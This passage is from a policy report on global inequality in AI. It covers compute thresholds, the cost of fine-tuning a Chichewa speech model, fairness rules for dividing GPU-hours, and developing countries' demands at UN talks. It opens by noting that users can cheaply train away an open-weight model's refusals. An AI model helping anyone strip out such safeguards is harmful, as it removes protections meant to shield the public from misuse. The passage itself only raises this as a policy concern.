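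A duty to control how people use a model would be hardest on open-weight developers. The owner of a closed model can block dangerous requests, but no developer can do this for a copy on someone else's computer, and users can cheaply train away the model's refusals. The danger is real, but a rule written with closed models in mind could end open releases near the frontier, and both competition and research in poorer countries depend on those releases.

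Lawmakers can spare small developers by applying rules only above a threshold. A threshold based on training compute is easy to check but soon goes out of date, because better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less compute each year. A revenue threshold protects start-ups and universities, but it also exempts a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing yet. A threshold based on dangerous capabilities fits the purpose best, although someone has to test each model to see whether the rules apply. Regulators could use compute to decide which models to test, then use the test results to decide which duties to impose.

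Public testing would spare new developers much of the cost. If a government institute paid for the tests and published the standards, a start-up could meet the same requirements as Google without building its own evaluation team. The institute would have to keep some questions secret so that developers could not train for them. It would also need enough staff to avoid long queues. If closed models keep improving at their recent pace, the tasks that rivals' models can handle would become about 46 percent longer while a start-up waited three months for its test.

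Government-led talks could keep the largest companies from writing the standards for everyone else. The Frontier Model Forum has no start-ups among its members, and SpaceXAI is not a member. Officials could invite smaller developers and customers, publish the agenda and exclude any discussion of prices or release plans. An official's presence does not by itself make an agreement between rivals lawful, so officials would still need legal authority to order a delay. Trump rejected the September calls for regulation but later promised an AI task force and an "AI czar", who could at least convene such talks.

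## What researchers need and which countries lack it

Safety rules affect which models reach researchers in other countries. What those researchers can do with a model also depends on their chips, power supply, internet connection, data, training and contacts. Rich countries have more of all of these, but the gaps do not all limit the same kinds of research.

The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* (2025) groups the foundations a country needs for AI into "four Cs": connectivity (internet and electricity), compute, context (data that suits local conditions) and competency (skills). Its figures show how far apart the richest and poorest countries are:

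| Measure | High-income countries | Low-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| Share of rented data-centre capacity, June 2025 | 77% | Less than 0.1% |
| Share of US cloud-computing exports | 84% | Almost none |
| Cost of a 5-gigabyte broadband plan, 2024 | Less than 3% of monthly income | 29% of monthly income |
| Internet data used per person, 2023 | 1,400 gigabytes | 5 to 6 gigabytes |
| People online, 2024 | Nearly all | About a quarter |

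Middle-income countries fall in between. Upper-middle-income countries, such as China and Brazil, have 18 percent of the data-centre capacity, and lower-middle-income ones, such as India and Nigeria, have 5 percent.

### Where the AI chips are

In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins (2024) made the first map of the AI chips that cloud companies rent to the public. In October 2023 they used the websites of six large American and Chinese cloud companies to list every cloud region, meaning a cluster of data centres that customers choose by location. For each region they recorded which of five Nvidia chips customers could rent. The important ones were the V100 from 2017, the A100 from 2020 and the H100, which was the most powerful at the time. They also interviewed ten experts to help explain how the chips were distributed.

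Lehdonvirta and colleagues found 187 cloud regions in 39 countries, but only 101 regions, in 30 countries, had any of the AI chips they looked for. Seventeen countries had A100s or H100s, which are good enough for training models, and the researchers call these countries the Compute North. Another 13 had only V100s, which are better suited to running trained models, and form the Compute South. Every other country is in the Compute Desert. The names follow geography only loosely. India is in the North, Norway and Belgium are in the Desert, and Taiwan, which makes the chips, is in the South. Lehdonvirta told TIME that the terms are just an analogy.

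The same researchers repeated the census for *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025), adding three European cloud companies. They counted 225 regions, 132 of which had AI chips, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. It reports that the 132 were in 33 countries, 24 of which had chips suitable for training. Other accounts, including *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, give 32 countries. American companies ran 87 of the 132 regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*.

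The increase from 17 to 24 countries with training chips may not show quick progress, because the two counts are not fully comparable. In 2023, Argentina, Chile and Peru each had a cloud region with V100s. In 2025, Brazil was the only South American country counted, and South Africa the only African one. Either the cloud companies withdrew the old chips or the researchers stopped counting them.

The OECD now runs an automated version of the census, described in *AI compute*. It sorts chips by whether they can train models, only fine-tune and run them, or only run them. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on new data. The OECD puts the V100 in the middle group, so the Compute South may be better equipped for research than the original labels suggest.

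All of these counts treat a region with 50 chips the same as one with 50,000. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) partly fills this gap with figures for the 500 largest known AI computing clusters. In 2025, the United States had 75 percent of these clusters' combined computing power, China had 15 percent and the rest of the world had 10 percent. Many of the clusters belong to companies that do not rent them out, so most American academics cannot use them either. Companies produced 91 percent of the notable AI models released in 2025.

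The Oxford maps are a better measure of governments' power than of researchers' access. Lehdonvirta and colleagues asked which countries could enforce rules on AI through the data centres on their soil. A researcher can often send a training job to another country, and the experts the team interviewed said this usually reduces performance only slightly. Sending a job abroad is harder when it uses medical records or other data that may not legally leave the country. Few people in poor countries seem to rent chips abroad, since only 2 percent of American cloud exports go to lower-middle-income countries and almost none to low-income ones. For most researchers there, price is probably a bigger obstacle than distance.

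### Electricity and internet connections

Open weights are free, but researchers must pay for the data to download them, and large models take days on a slow connection. At 143 megabits per second, the median speed in high-income countries, a one-terabyte model with a trillion parameters takes about 16 hours. In poorer countries, where the median is below 25 megabits per second, it takes at least 3.7 days if the connection never drops, and uses up two hundred 5-gigabyte broadband plans. A speech model with 1.5 billion parameters, at two bytes each, is only 3 gigabytes and would download in 16 minutes at 25 megabits per second.

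The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) lists power among the gaps that could leave developing countries behind. If the power fails every 12 hours, a 60-hour training run will never finish unless the computer saves its progress along the way. If it saves every hour, each failure sets the run back by about half an hour, plus the time without power. Researchers who have been taught to save their progress can therefore partly make up for a bad electricity supply.

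### Data in local languages

About 19 percent of people speak English, but English accounts for 45 percent of web addresses, 56 percent of the open datasets on Hugging Face and 98 percent of scientific papers. The United Nations panel notes that AI development covers only a small fraction of the more than 7,000 languages people speak. It also cites an estimate that over 1,000 languages now have the social, digital and data foundations to be properly included. Those languages probably lack mainly money and work on datasets.

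Speech may be easier to find than text. Only 21 percent of YouTube videos are in English, and the World Bank sees audio and video as a way for other languages to catch up. But a recording is much less useful for training a speech recogniser until someone has transcribed it.

Missing data also makes models less safe. The UN panel reports that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little machine-readable text than in English. Researchers who speak those languages are best placed to find such failures, but they need test questions that nobody has written yet.

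### Trained people and conference travel

China and the United States each have 21 percent of the world's information-technology specialists and India has 15 percent, while low-income countries together have less than 1 percent. Africa has roughly 236 researchers across all fields per million people, compared with 4,240 in Europe (Farooq and Nganhane, 2026). Universities struggle to close these gaps because companies pay the best teachers more. In a survey of African universities cited by the World Bank, 40 percent had not updated their computing courses in more than five years.

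Many people who do get good training leave their countries. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) finds that the United States still dominates in attracting top AI talent. It also finds that AI-related activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, is only slightly lower in middle-income countries than in high-income ones. So skills are a much smaller problem in Brazil or India than in Malawi, at least for adapting existing software.

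The four Cs leave out travel to conferences, where researchers find collaborators and jobs. Money is one obstacle, since a $2,000 trip would cost someone earning $200 a month ten months' pay. Visas are another, and they can stop a researcher even when someone else pays for the trip. In 2018 and 2019, Canada refused visas to dozens of researchers, most of them African, who wanted to attend NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences. African researchers have built alternatives closer to home, including the Deep Learning Indaba, an annual meeting that began in 2017, and Masakhane, an online community that has worked on African languages since 2019. These do a lot for local training, but they do not bring researchers together in person with the leading developers. Poorer countries are also absent from many policy meetings. According to the UN panel, 118 countries take no part in the major discussions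 on AI governance.

### Access to leading models

*Artificial Intelligence for the few* tests whether people can afford ChatGPT by borrowing a United Nations target for broadband, which says that a basic service should cost no more than 2 percent of average income. A $20 monthly subscription costs $240 a year, so it passes where average income is at least

$240 / 0.02 = $12,000

The article concludes that only a handful of wealthy countries pass. That seems too few, because dozens of countries are above the World Bank's high-income threshold, which is itself higher than $12,000. But no low-income country comes close. No country passes for the $200 subscription, and in Uganda, Tanzania, Pakistan and Haiti a year of it costs more than the average annual income.

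Researchers without a subscription can use free accounts or pay by the token. Middle-income countries produced more than 40 percent of ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025, according to the World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025), and much of it must have come from free accounts. For those who pay by the token, $20 buys about 154 million tokens at the average price for open models ($0.13 per million) and 500,000 output tokens at Claude Fable 5.2's price ($40 per million). Speakers of smaller languages get less for their money from either, because models usually split text in languages that are rare in their training data into more and shorter tokens.

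Open-weight models are therefore the realistic choice for most researchers on low pay. The World Bank reports that the share of notable new models with open weights has fallen steadily since 2020, which is worrying for these researchers.

### A speech model for Chichewa

A single project shows how these gaps combine. Suppose a lecturer in Malawi wants to build software that transcribes speech in Chichewa, the country's most widely spoken language. She earns $200 a month, a little more than the early-career researchers at recent courses in Nigeria. She plans to fine-tune an open speech model with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 hours of recordings. The broadband price in the table is the World Bank's average for low-income countries, and the other costs are illustrative.

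| Step | What it takes | Cost | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record and transcribe | 500 hours of typing at $1.25 an hour | $625 | No money for transcribers, or no agreed spelling |
| Download the model, upload the recordings | About 15 gigabytes, or three broadband plans | 87% of an average month's income | A slow or expensive connection |
| Fine-tune | 50 hours on a rented chip at $2 an hour | $100 | No foreign currency, or no idea how to start |
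| Test | New recordings from other speakers and regions | $60 | No independent test data |
| Present the results | One conference abroad | $2,000 | No grant or no visa |

The testing step is easy to underestimate. Researchers usually score speech recognition by its word error rate:

error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) / words actually spoken

If a speaker says 200 words and the software gets 20 wrong, misses 6 and adds 4, the error rate is 15 percent. The lecturer has to measure this on speakers who are not in the training data. Otherwise she might publish a model that works only for her own students.

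In this example, compute costs less than a sixth as much as transcription. But if she trained a model from scratch, a run of 10,000 chip-hours would cost $20,000, more than eight years of her salary. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* found that most countries with national model projects fine-tune open-weight models on local data, and the cost of training from scratch is one reason. Hardware is the main barrier to building large models, but data and pay may be much bigger barriers to adapting a small one.

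### Whether hardware is the main barrier

Many programs for researchers in poor countries provide computers or computing time, with good reason. Alexander Tsado and two colleagues wrote in 2024 that only 5 percent of Africa's AI talent had the computing power it needed. People who already know how to train models can start using a chip as soon as they get it.

An instructor who taught machine learning and computational neuroscience in Malawi and Nigeria in 2025 and 2026 concluded instead that the students had good research questions but lacked money, spare time and awareness of what current tools could do. The students ranged from undergraduates to lecturers with doctorates, and many thought they could learn programming only by going abroad.

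An instructor in Nigeria wanted to show a class how to train a program that tracks animals' body parts in video, but trying it on a laptop caused a crash. When the course ran again, the instructor used an AI model to write a much simpler script, which measures how long an animal spends in chosen parts of the picture. It ran on the students' old computers, and by the end of the course they were using it for their own research questions. Better hardware would have solved the original problem, but knowing which method to choose made it unnecessary, at least for those questions.

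The best evidence for training comes from Malawi. After a course there in March 2025, the teachers mentored the most able students for a year, and those students then taught the next course on their own. But this is a single case with no measurement of what the students learned, and the instructor has an interest in training appearing effective, having co-founded an organisation that provides it.

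Evidence from companies supports this. The World Bank finds that firms' main reasons for not adopting AI are lack of knowledge and high costs. Asharq Al-Awsat's *World Bank Calls on Developing Countries to Embrace AI for Better Governance* (2026) quotes the bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, as saying that developing countries "do not need large models or big data centers" to benefit. His claim is convincing for firms that want to use AI, but less so for scientists who want to study how large models work, because they usually need to run the models on good chips.

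The first barrier researchers face therefore depends on their research, and removing it often leaves them facing another. Suppose a university has enough compute for 10 percent of its planned projects and enough trained staff for 20 percent. Unlimited compute would only double the number of projects it could run, because any more would require more staff.

### Whether AI agents lower the barrier

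AI agents could relieve the shortage of programming skills. A biologist can now describe an analysis in ordinary language and have an agent write the code, run it and correct its mistakes. As agents handle longer tasks, researchers depend less on knowing how to program and more on knowing what to ask, which should help people with good questions and little technical training.

Experiments with earlier tools give this some support. Peng and colleagues found in 2023 that professional programmers with an AI coding assistant finished a task 55.8 percent faster than those without one. The gain seemed larger for less experienced programmers, although that result was uncertain. Bonabi and colleagues found that when Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT, productivity fell mainly among the newest programmers. But even the beginners in these studies could already program, unlike many of the students in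 Nigeria.

The Italian result was less encouraging for beginners, who had still not recovered four weeks after the ban ended. This may mean that they had come to depend on the tool. Skills improved most among people who already had some experience. Prather and colleagues found that AI could widen the gap between stronger and weaker students learning to program. An agent can produce an analysis that runs without errors but reaches the wrong result, and a beginner is unlikely to notice. One student at the African courses rejected a textbook's account of how nerve cells fire because ChatGPT contradicted it.

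Researchers who lack a skill can also use an agent to make up for it, but they may then lack the money, because agents use far more tokens than a chatbot. A job that takes 2 million output tokens would cost $80 with Claude Fable 5.2. That is two-fifths of the Malawian lecturer's monthly pay, while a laboratory with a $10,000 budget could run 125 such jobs. With an open model at the average price, the same job would cost 26 cents. The cheaper model may need several attempts and more checking, but she can afford them at that price.

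The barrier to computational research is almost certainly lower than it was three years ago for someone with a working internet connection and access to a good open model. But the gap between countries may be growing, because well-funded laboratories heard about agents first and can run many more of them. Agents also can't supply some of the missing inputs. An agent could write the lecturer's training code and work out why a run failed, but people in Malawi would still have to record and transcribe the 100 hours of Chichewa.

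## What would count as fair access

People who agree that a lecturer in Malawi has too little to work with may still disagree about who should get the next available chip. Some would divide computing time equally among all people, some would give every researcher the same chance at it, and others would only make sure that everyone has enough. Philosophers have debated these standards since the 1970s, mostly with income in mind. The differences are easier to see when dividing a fixed amount of compute.

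### One million GPU-hours

A GPU-hour is an hour's use of one graphics processing unit, the usual kind of AI chip. Suppose a fund has a million GPU-hours to give to three invented countries this year:

| Country | People | Researchers | GPU-hours already | Hours per researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 million | 1,000 | 9 million | 9,000 |
| B | 100 million | 200 | 300,000 | 1,500 |
| C | 50 million | 50 | None | 0 |

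Five rules would divide the million hours very differently:

| Rule | A gets | B gets | C gets | Hours per researcher afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal share per person | 250,000 | 500,000 | 250,000 | A 9,250; B 4,000; C 5,000 |
| Equal share per researcher | 800,000 | 160,000 | 40,000 | A 9,800; B 2,300; C 800 |
| Minimum of 2,500 hours per researcher | 0 | 200,000 | 125,000 | A 9,000; B 2,500; C 2,500 |
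| Priority to the worst-off researchers | 0 | 740,000 | 260,000 | A 9,000; B 5,200; C 5,200 |
| Reward for contribution | 968,000 | 32,000 | 0 | A 9,968; B 1,661; C 0 |

Under the priority rule, C's researchers receive hours until they have as many as B's, and then both groups rise together until the million runs out:

(300,000 + 1,000,000) / (200 + 50) = 5,200 hours each

That is about seven months' use of one chip. A's researchers already have more, so they get nothing. The minimum uses 325,000 hours and leaves 675,000 for any other purpose. The last row uses the hours a country already has as a crude measure of its contribution to AI.

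### Equal shares per person

The simplest argument for giving every person the same share is that nobody chooses where to be born. Philosophers have developed this argument most fully for land, oil and minerals. Steiner (2009), in *Left Libertarianism and the Ownership of Natural Resources*, argues that rights to natural resources entitle each person to an unconditional grant of capital. The underlying idea is that nobody made these resources, so everyone has an equal birthright to the benefits. *Natural Resources* sets out this idea in order to challenge it.

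Compute is a harder case because people made it. Miller (2021) points out that equal division treats resources like manna, the food in the Bible that fell overnight and only had to be gathered and cooked. Chips come from factories that somebody planned and paid for. The Cairo Review's *Silicon Borders*, an essay on justice and AI infrastructure, suggests that compute increasingly works like a critical natural resource because economies depend on it. That dependence explains why access matters, but people can still own essential goods they produce, as bakers own their bread.

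A better reply is that today's chipmakers inherited most of their knowledge from earlier generations. Crooked Timber's *Global justice* (2006) makes the related point that, given the history of colonialism, peoples cannot simply treat the social resources they inherited as their own creation. This supports a claim to some of the benefits of AI, though not obviously to an equal share.

The result also depends on whether one divides only the new hours or all of them. Equal shares of the new million give A as much as C, although A already has 9 million hours. Equal shares of all 10.3 million would entitle A to only 2.6 million, so it would get no new hours. B would then receive about 567,000 of the new hours and C about 433,000.

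### Equal opportunity for researchers of equal ability

Scientists tend to prefer a standard based on the individual researcher, regardless of nationality. In *An Egalitarian Law of Peoples*, Pogge (1994) provides a philosophical basis for this standard by applying to the world three tests that John Rawls had applied within a single country. The first is that people should have roughly equal influence on the international decisions that shape their lives. The second is that equally talented and motivated people should have similar chances of a good education and profession, whichever society they come from. The third is that institutions that produce inequality should do as much as possible for the worst off.

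The second test suggests giving a researcher in C the same chance of getting compute as an equally able one in A, which also directs the hours to people who can use them. But the number of researchers is itself a result of unequal opportunity. A has 20 researchers per million people, B has two and C has one. If talent is equally common everywhere, B would have 2,000 researchers and C 1,000 at A's rate. Dividing the million hours among all 4,000 actual and potential researchers gives A 250,000 hours, B 500,000 and C 250,000, the same as equal shares per person.

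But someone who has never had the chance to learn programming cannot do much with a GPU-hour. A fund that took equal opportunity seriously would spend a good part of its money on universities in B and C. It would also have to be careful about judging applicants by their publications, because A's researchers have had far more compute for their work.

### Rawls, Beitz and Pogge on duties across borders

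All of this assumes that A owes something to people in B and C, which philosophers dispute. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls argued that inequalities are just only if they benefit the worst-off, but he applied this rule, the difference principle, only within a state.

*Political theory and international relations* (Beitz, 1979) argues for a fair division of resources and wealth among people throughout the world. Beitz holds that even if countries never traded, those with plentiful natural resources would owe the others a fair chance to meet basic needs and build just institutions. Once countries trade, he argues, they take part in a single system of cooperation, and the difference principle applies to all of them. He concludes that "we should not view national boundaries as having fundamental moral significance" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive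 Justice*, 2013).

AI chips seem to fit Beitz's account well, because their supply chain runs through several countries. But the philosopher Brian Barry objected that trade alone does not create such duties, since prehistoric peoples exchanged pottery and weapons without becoming partners in a common enterprise.

*The Law of Peoples* (Rawls, 1999) gives a more limited account of duties between countries. Well-run societies must help those that lack the conditions for a just or at least decent government. The aim is for a society to be able to manage its own affairs, and the duty ends once it can, even if it is still fairly poor. Rawls thought that a country's wealth depends mainly on its political culture. His examples were Japan, which did well with few resources, and Argentina, which had serious difficulties despite having many.

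Pogge believes that this puts too much of the blame for poverty on poor countries. He argues that the design of the global order helps determine how much harm a bad national decision does. In *The international significance of human rights*, Pogge (2000) adds that people have a duty not to help impose an unjust order when feasible reforms would significantly improve human rights. This duty is stronger than a duty to be generous, because it requires the rich to stop taking part in a wrong. *Do We Owe the Global Poor Assistance or Rectification?*, a 2005 reply to Pogge, disputes the premise that the global order harms the poor and argues that the order plausibly deserves credit for considerable improvements in their lives.

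Thomas Nagel is more restrictive than Rawls, holding that duties of justice arise only among people who share a coercive government that acts in their name. On this view, A must help starving people in C, but it owes C's researchers nothing as a matter of justice. Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel reply that international bodies can be coercive too. Countries are formally free to leave the World Trade Organization, but few could manage without access to its members' markets.

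For Beitz, the gap between 9,000 hours and none needs a justification that C's people could accept, while for Rawls it matters only if it stops C from governing itself well. Even Rawls's standard could require some research access, though not a frontier laboratory in every country, because a government that cannot test the AI systems its hospitals and ministries buy is not fully managing its own affairs.

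### A guaranteed minimum

A minimum is the standard closest to Rawls's duty of assistance. It requires few resources and ends once everyone reaches the minimum, so people who reject global equality can accept it. Under this standard, once everyone in the example has 2,500 hours, nobody in B or C would have grounds to complain if the fund gave the remaining 675,000 hours to A.

Whether the minimum is enough depends on what it is supposed to make possible. The speech model for Chichewa in the earlier example took 50 hours to fine-tune, so 2,500 hours would cover 50 projects of that size. They would cover only a quarter of a 10,000-hour training run, although C's researchers could combine their 125,000 hours and complete 12 such runs. A fixed minimum also falls further behind as other countries' compute grows. C's researchers would start with 28 percent as much compute as A's, but would have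 only 14 percent if A's supply doubled the following year.

In *Global justice without end?*, Tasioulas accepts a target and a cut-off but thinks Rawls sets the target too low. Raising it brings the minimum closer to the more egalitarian standards. A minimum of 5,200 hours per researcher would use the whole million and match the priority rule exactly. Rawls recognised that his duty of assistance and an egalitarian principle with a target could be much the same, depending on where each one stops.

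A minimum can also discourage governments from buying chips. If B bought 100,000 more hours, the fund would cut its grant by 100,000, and B's researchers would be no better off. Under the priority rule, the same purchase would reduce B's grant by only 20,000, because C would share the benefit. A fund could solve this problem by not counting part of what a government has bought.

### Priority to the worst-off

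Priority is attractive because an extra hour usually matters most to someone who has very few. A thousand more hours would give a researcher in A 11 percent more compute and one in B 67 percent more. They would let a researcher in C, who could otherwise only read about experiments, run them.

But the worst-off researchers are rarely the worst-off people. A university lecturer in C may be much richer than a farmer there. Suppose a team in A could use 200,000 hours to develop a malaria vaccine for those farmers, while the best project in C would mainly advance a few careers. The difference principle, which concerns people's overall prospects, could then favour giving the hours to A.

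This is a serious problem for anyone who uses the difference principle to argue for research access, but A's laboratories should have to show that the benefits will reach C. Rich countries have often promised that poor ones will benefit from research done elsewhere. Researchers in C are also more likely to notice a disease or a language that A's scientists ignore. A fund could give most of its hours to the worst-off researchers and reserve some for projects in any country that help the poorest people.

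### Reward for contribution

Firms and governments that pay for data centres expect to benefit from them, and some would stop building if they had to give the benefits away. Rawls offers a moral argument for letting those who invest keep the benefits. He imagines two equally wealthy countries, one of which saves and industrialises while the other prefers a more leisurely, pastoral life. Decades later, the first is twice as rich. Rawls thinks it would be wrong to tax the first country to compensate the second for its free choice.

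A gap in compute could arise in the same way. If A and B had both started with 300,000 hours and A had increased its hours by 40 percent a year, A would have about 8.7 million after ten years. Rawls's argument works only if both countries were free to choose and started equal, and few poor countries started equal with the United States. The Stanford Encyclopedia also notes that Rawls respects the decisions of some undemocratic governments, so people could end up poor because of policies they had no part in making. Children also inherit the results of choices made before they were born.

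Poor countries can also make claims based on contribution, because their workers label data and their land supplies minerals, energy and water. Rewarding these contributions at market prices might not give poor countries much, since a mineral like gallium makes up so little of a chip's cost. Rewarding contributions by how much the industry would lose without them could give these countries a great deal more, but ASML and TSMC could then make even larger claims. A country like C would get nothing by either measure if it had no minerals or data that anyone wanted.

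### Freedom from dependence on another state's permission

C could receive 260,000 hours and still be in a weak position if all of them were in A's data centres. An essay in the Cairo Review argues that power comes from the ability to cut off access, even if no one uses it. The Reagan administration, it notes, spent years debating whether India could buy an American supercomputer before approving a mid-powered model. It also cites Elon Musk's remark that Ukraine's front line would collapse if he turned off Starlink, his company's satellite internet service. Researchers who depend on A may avoid criticising its government, and C's diplomats may be careful how they vote.

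Independence is expensive, though. Suppose C's budget would buy either 260,000 hours in A's data centres or 130,000 on its own machines. If there is a 20 percent chance that A will cut off access for the year, C can expect an average of 208,000 remote hours, which is still more than its own machines would provide. Its own machines would provide more hours on average only if the chance were above 50 percent. But if C relied entirely on remote access, a cut-off would stop all its research for the year. Splitting the budget would give C 130,000 remote hours and 65,000 of its own, so it could continue some research during a cut-off.

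No country is fully independent in AI. Even the United States relies on Taiwanese chip factories and Dutch chipmaking machines. A more realistic aim is to ensure that no single government can stop a country's research. Having several suppliers helps, and so does downloading open weights, because nobody can take them back afterwards.

The way rich countries give help also matters. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of AI Benefit Sharing* warns that sharing can mirror dependency, and that earlier international arrangements rarely changed the balance of power. Pogge proposed a tax on natural resources partly to avoid such dependency. Countries would pay when they extracted oil or minerals, and poorer countries would receive the money as a right. Since no donor would choose the recipients, none could demand favours in return. A tax set at 1 percent of world output would have raised about $270 billion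 in 1994, and a $2 levy on each barrel of oil would have supplied about a sixth of that. A corrupt government could still lose its payments, but under general rules instead of one donor's judgement.

### A voice in making the rules

If each country voted for the rule that gave it the most, A would choose reward for contribution, while B and C would choose priority to the worst-off. Priority wins two to one if each country has one vote, and it also wins if votes are weighted by population. Reward for contribution wins if votes are weighted by number of researchers, which gives A 80 percent of the votes, or by existing compute, which gives it 97 percent. The way votes are allocated can therefore determine the outcome before anyone discusses fairness.

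Rawls's veil of ignorance is one way around this. A delegate who did not know which country she represented, and who wanted to protect its researchers from the worst result, would choose priority, because it gives everyone at least 5,200 hours. Rawls would not expect delegates to reason this way about the distribution of wealth between countries, because he assumed that they care only about having just institutions at home. Pogge replies that if they care even slightly about their people's standard of living, they have reason to prefer a more equal arrangement.

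New America's *Unlocking a Just AI Transition* gives a more practical reason for an equal voice: AI affects societies that do not build it. But under equal voting, A may stop supplying the million hours if it loses every vote. A government's vote may also do little for its country's researchers, particularly if the government distrusts universities or wants AI mainly for surveillance.

An invitation to a meeting also doesn't guarantee influence there. The first United Nations dialogue on AI governance, in July 2026, attracted delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026). Beforehand, the G77's *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) had asked for travel support for developing countries' representatives. Afterwards, five civil-society coalitions complained in the Global Network Initiative's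 *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026) that women and Indigenous peoples were underrepresented and that outside groups had few chances to engage directly with governments. They asked for help with visas, more speaking roles and regional consultations before the next meeting. Visa help matters because someone who cannot attend cannot object in person while delegates are changing a draft.

### What developing countries and civil society ask for

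Demand for a larger role in AI governance has grown quickly. *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (Dunya News, 2026) reports that 128 delegations raised AI at the United Nations in September 2026, up from five in 2022. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, told the Security Council that developing countries should not become "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere".

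The Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries that speaks jointly with China, made a similar argument at the July dialogue. It said the next divide will increasingly concern the capacity to develop, govern and adapt technology. It asked for lasting support for universities and research centres, technology transfer, and freedom for countries to set their own policies. Its only request on funding was for "innovative voluntary financing options". That wording is easier for rich countries to accept, and it places no fixed obligation on China, which has far more compute than the rest of the bloc.

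The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, wants firmer commitments. Its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) calls for mandatory knowledge sharing and technology transfer, and for national control of training data as a "sovereign resource". It also warns that access without the capability to use AI is not inclusion. Of the standards above, the South Centre combines freedom from dependence, a voice in the rules, and a claim that countries should benefit from their national data because they contribute it.

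The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance went furthest in their joint statement of July 2026. According to CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* (2026), the Forum describes itself as a coalition of 45 civil-society organisations, and the Alliance has 26. The full text, in CIPESA's *Joint Statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), describes today's AI industry as a continuation of colonial patterns. It says a handful of American and Chinese companies control over 90 percent of the world's AI data-centre capacity, while communities in the South provide devalued labour, minerals, land, energy and water.

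The coalitions make five demands. They want an end to "AI extractivism", with minimum labour and environmental standards. They want countries to apply the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, which comes from climate agreements. Under this principle, all countries share responsibility for a problem, but those that did more to cause it or have more means do more to solve it. The coalitions also call for legal accountability for companies, data rules that recognise "development sovereignty", and a global public compute facility.

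Their case rests largely on rectifying past and present wrongs, which is closer to Pogge's argument than to Rawls's duty of assistance. If they are right about the wrongs, rich countries owe compensation even to countries that have already reached a minimum. But compensation requires an account of who harmed whom and by how much, which the statement does not include. A country that the AI industry has harmed little could also be among the poorest in compute, as C might be.

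Governments and civil society disagree about who should hold the power they want to regain. The South Centre would give developing countries control of national data, while the coalitions want communities to decide how others use their data. A government could therefore gain control of national data by taking it from the communities the coalitions want to protect. None of the statements includes a demand for equal GPU-hours per person. They emphasize the ability to build, govern and negotiate much more, and there was some agreement on that point at the dialogue, where the chairs saw growing support for building "capacity, not access alone", according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

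### The security objection

Equal access to a dangerous tool could be worse for everyone than unequal access. A model that helps scientists design vaccines might also help someone design a pathogen, and governments can use the same chips for medical research or for weapons. Supporters of access restrictions also argue that a lead over authoritarian rivals protects democracies and gives the leading country time to develop AI safely.

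The Cairo Review replies that claims of justice may be strict, so governments cannot simply weigh them against security. But safety is also a matter of justice. People in C have at least as strong a claim to protection from an engineered epidemic as their researchers have to GPU-hours, and they might suffer most from one because their hospitals are weaker. Giving priority to the worst-off could therefore support some restrictions. Civil society accepts this in part, since the five coalitions asked governments to ban or suspend AI systems that meaningfully increase chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats.

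The essay's other replies are stronger. Controls may fail to stop a determined rival, and a government that gains the power to cut off access may use it to protect its own companies. The argument about keeping a lead also barely applies to most research. A million GPU-hours equals about 114 chips running for a year, while training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months. Sharing that much would not bring anyone much closer to the frontier.

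Restrictions are easier to defend when they depend on the project rather than the researcher's nationality. Suppose each researcher in the example has one project, and 2 percent of the projects in every country involve methods that could help make a weapon. That is 20 projects in A, four in B and one in C. Reviewing those 25 would leave everyone else free to work. Barring B and C would stop 245 harmless projects without restricting the 20 risky ones in A.

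Nationality can still matter when the threat comes from a government. A ministry might seize a laboratory's chips after the review, and outsiders could not inspect what it did with them. In such cases, a rule against a whole country is defensible if it rests on evidence about that government's conduct, applies the same standard to A's allies, and is reconsidered by a set date. Affected researchers should also be able to apply individually to work under supervision elsewhere.

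Security conflicts most sharply with freedom from dependence. Remote access is safer because the host can watch for misuse and cut off access, but this also makes researchers dependent on the host. Chips in C and downloaded weights protect C's researchers from being cut off by a foreign government, but leave everyone else less protected against misuse. For ordinary research, such as speech recognition or crop disease, the risk is too small to justify letting a foreign host control access. For dangerous biology, supervised access is reasonable even though it is unequal, as long as people in every country face the same test.

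The same test can still exclude poor countries if passing it is expensive. Tshilidzi Marwala, the rector of the United Nations University, warns in the university's *The Algorithm Divide* that developers in developing countries may lose access to major markets because they cannot afford to prove that their products are safe. Research permits could have the same effect, since the Malawian lecturer could not afford a review fee that a well-funded laboratory in A could easily pay. A fair system would pay for her review and let scientists from countries like hers help write the test.

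## How compute, models and money could be shared

Even with a free safety review, the lecturer in Malawi would have no chips to train a model on. Her government could buy computing time for her, several governments could pool their computing time, or a developer could give away a model or some of its profits. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and Clare, 2025) sorts such schemes by whether countries receive the resources to build AI, access to finished systems, or a share of the money. A country that wants its own AI industry gains most from resources, but sharing them can also spread dangerous capabilities. Access is easier to arrange, though someone has to prevent misuse.

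### India's subsidised chips

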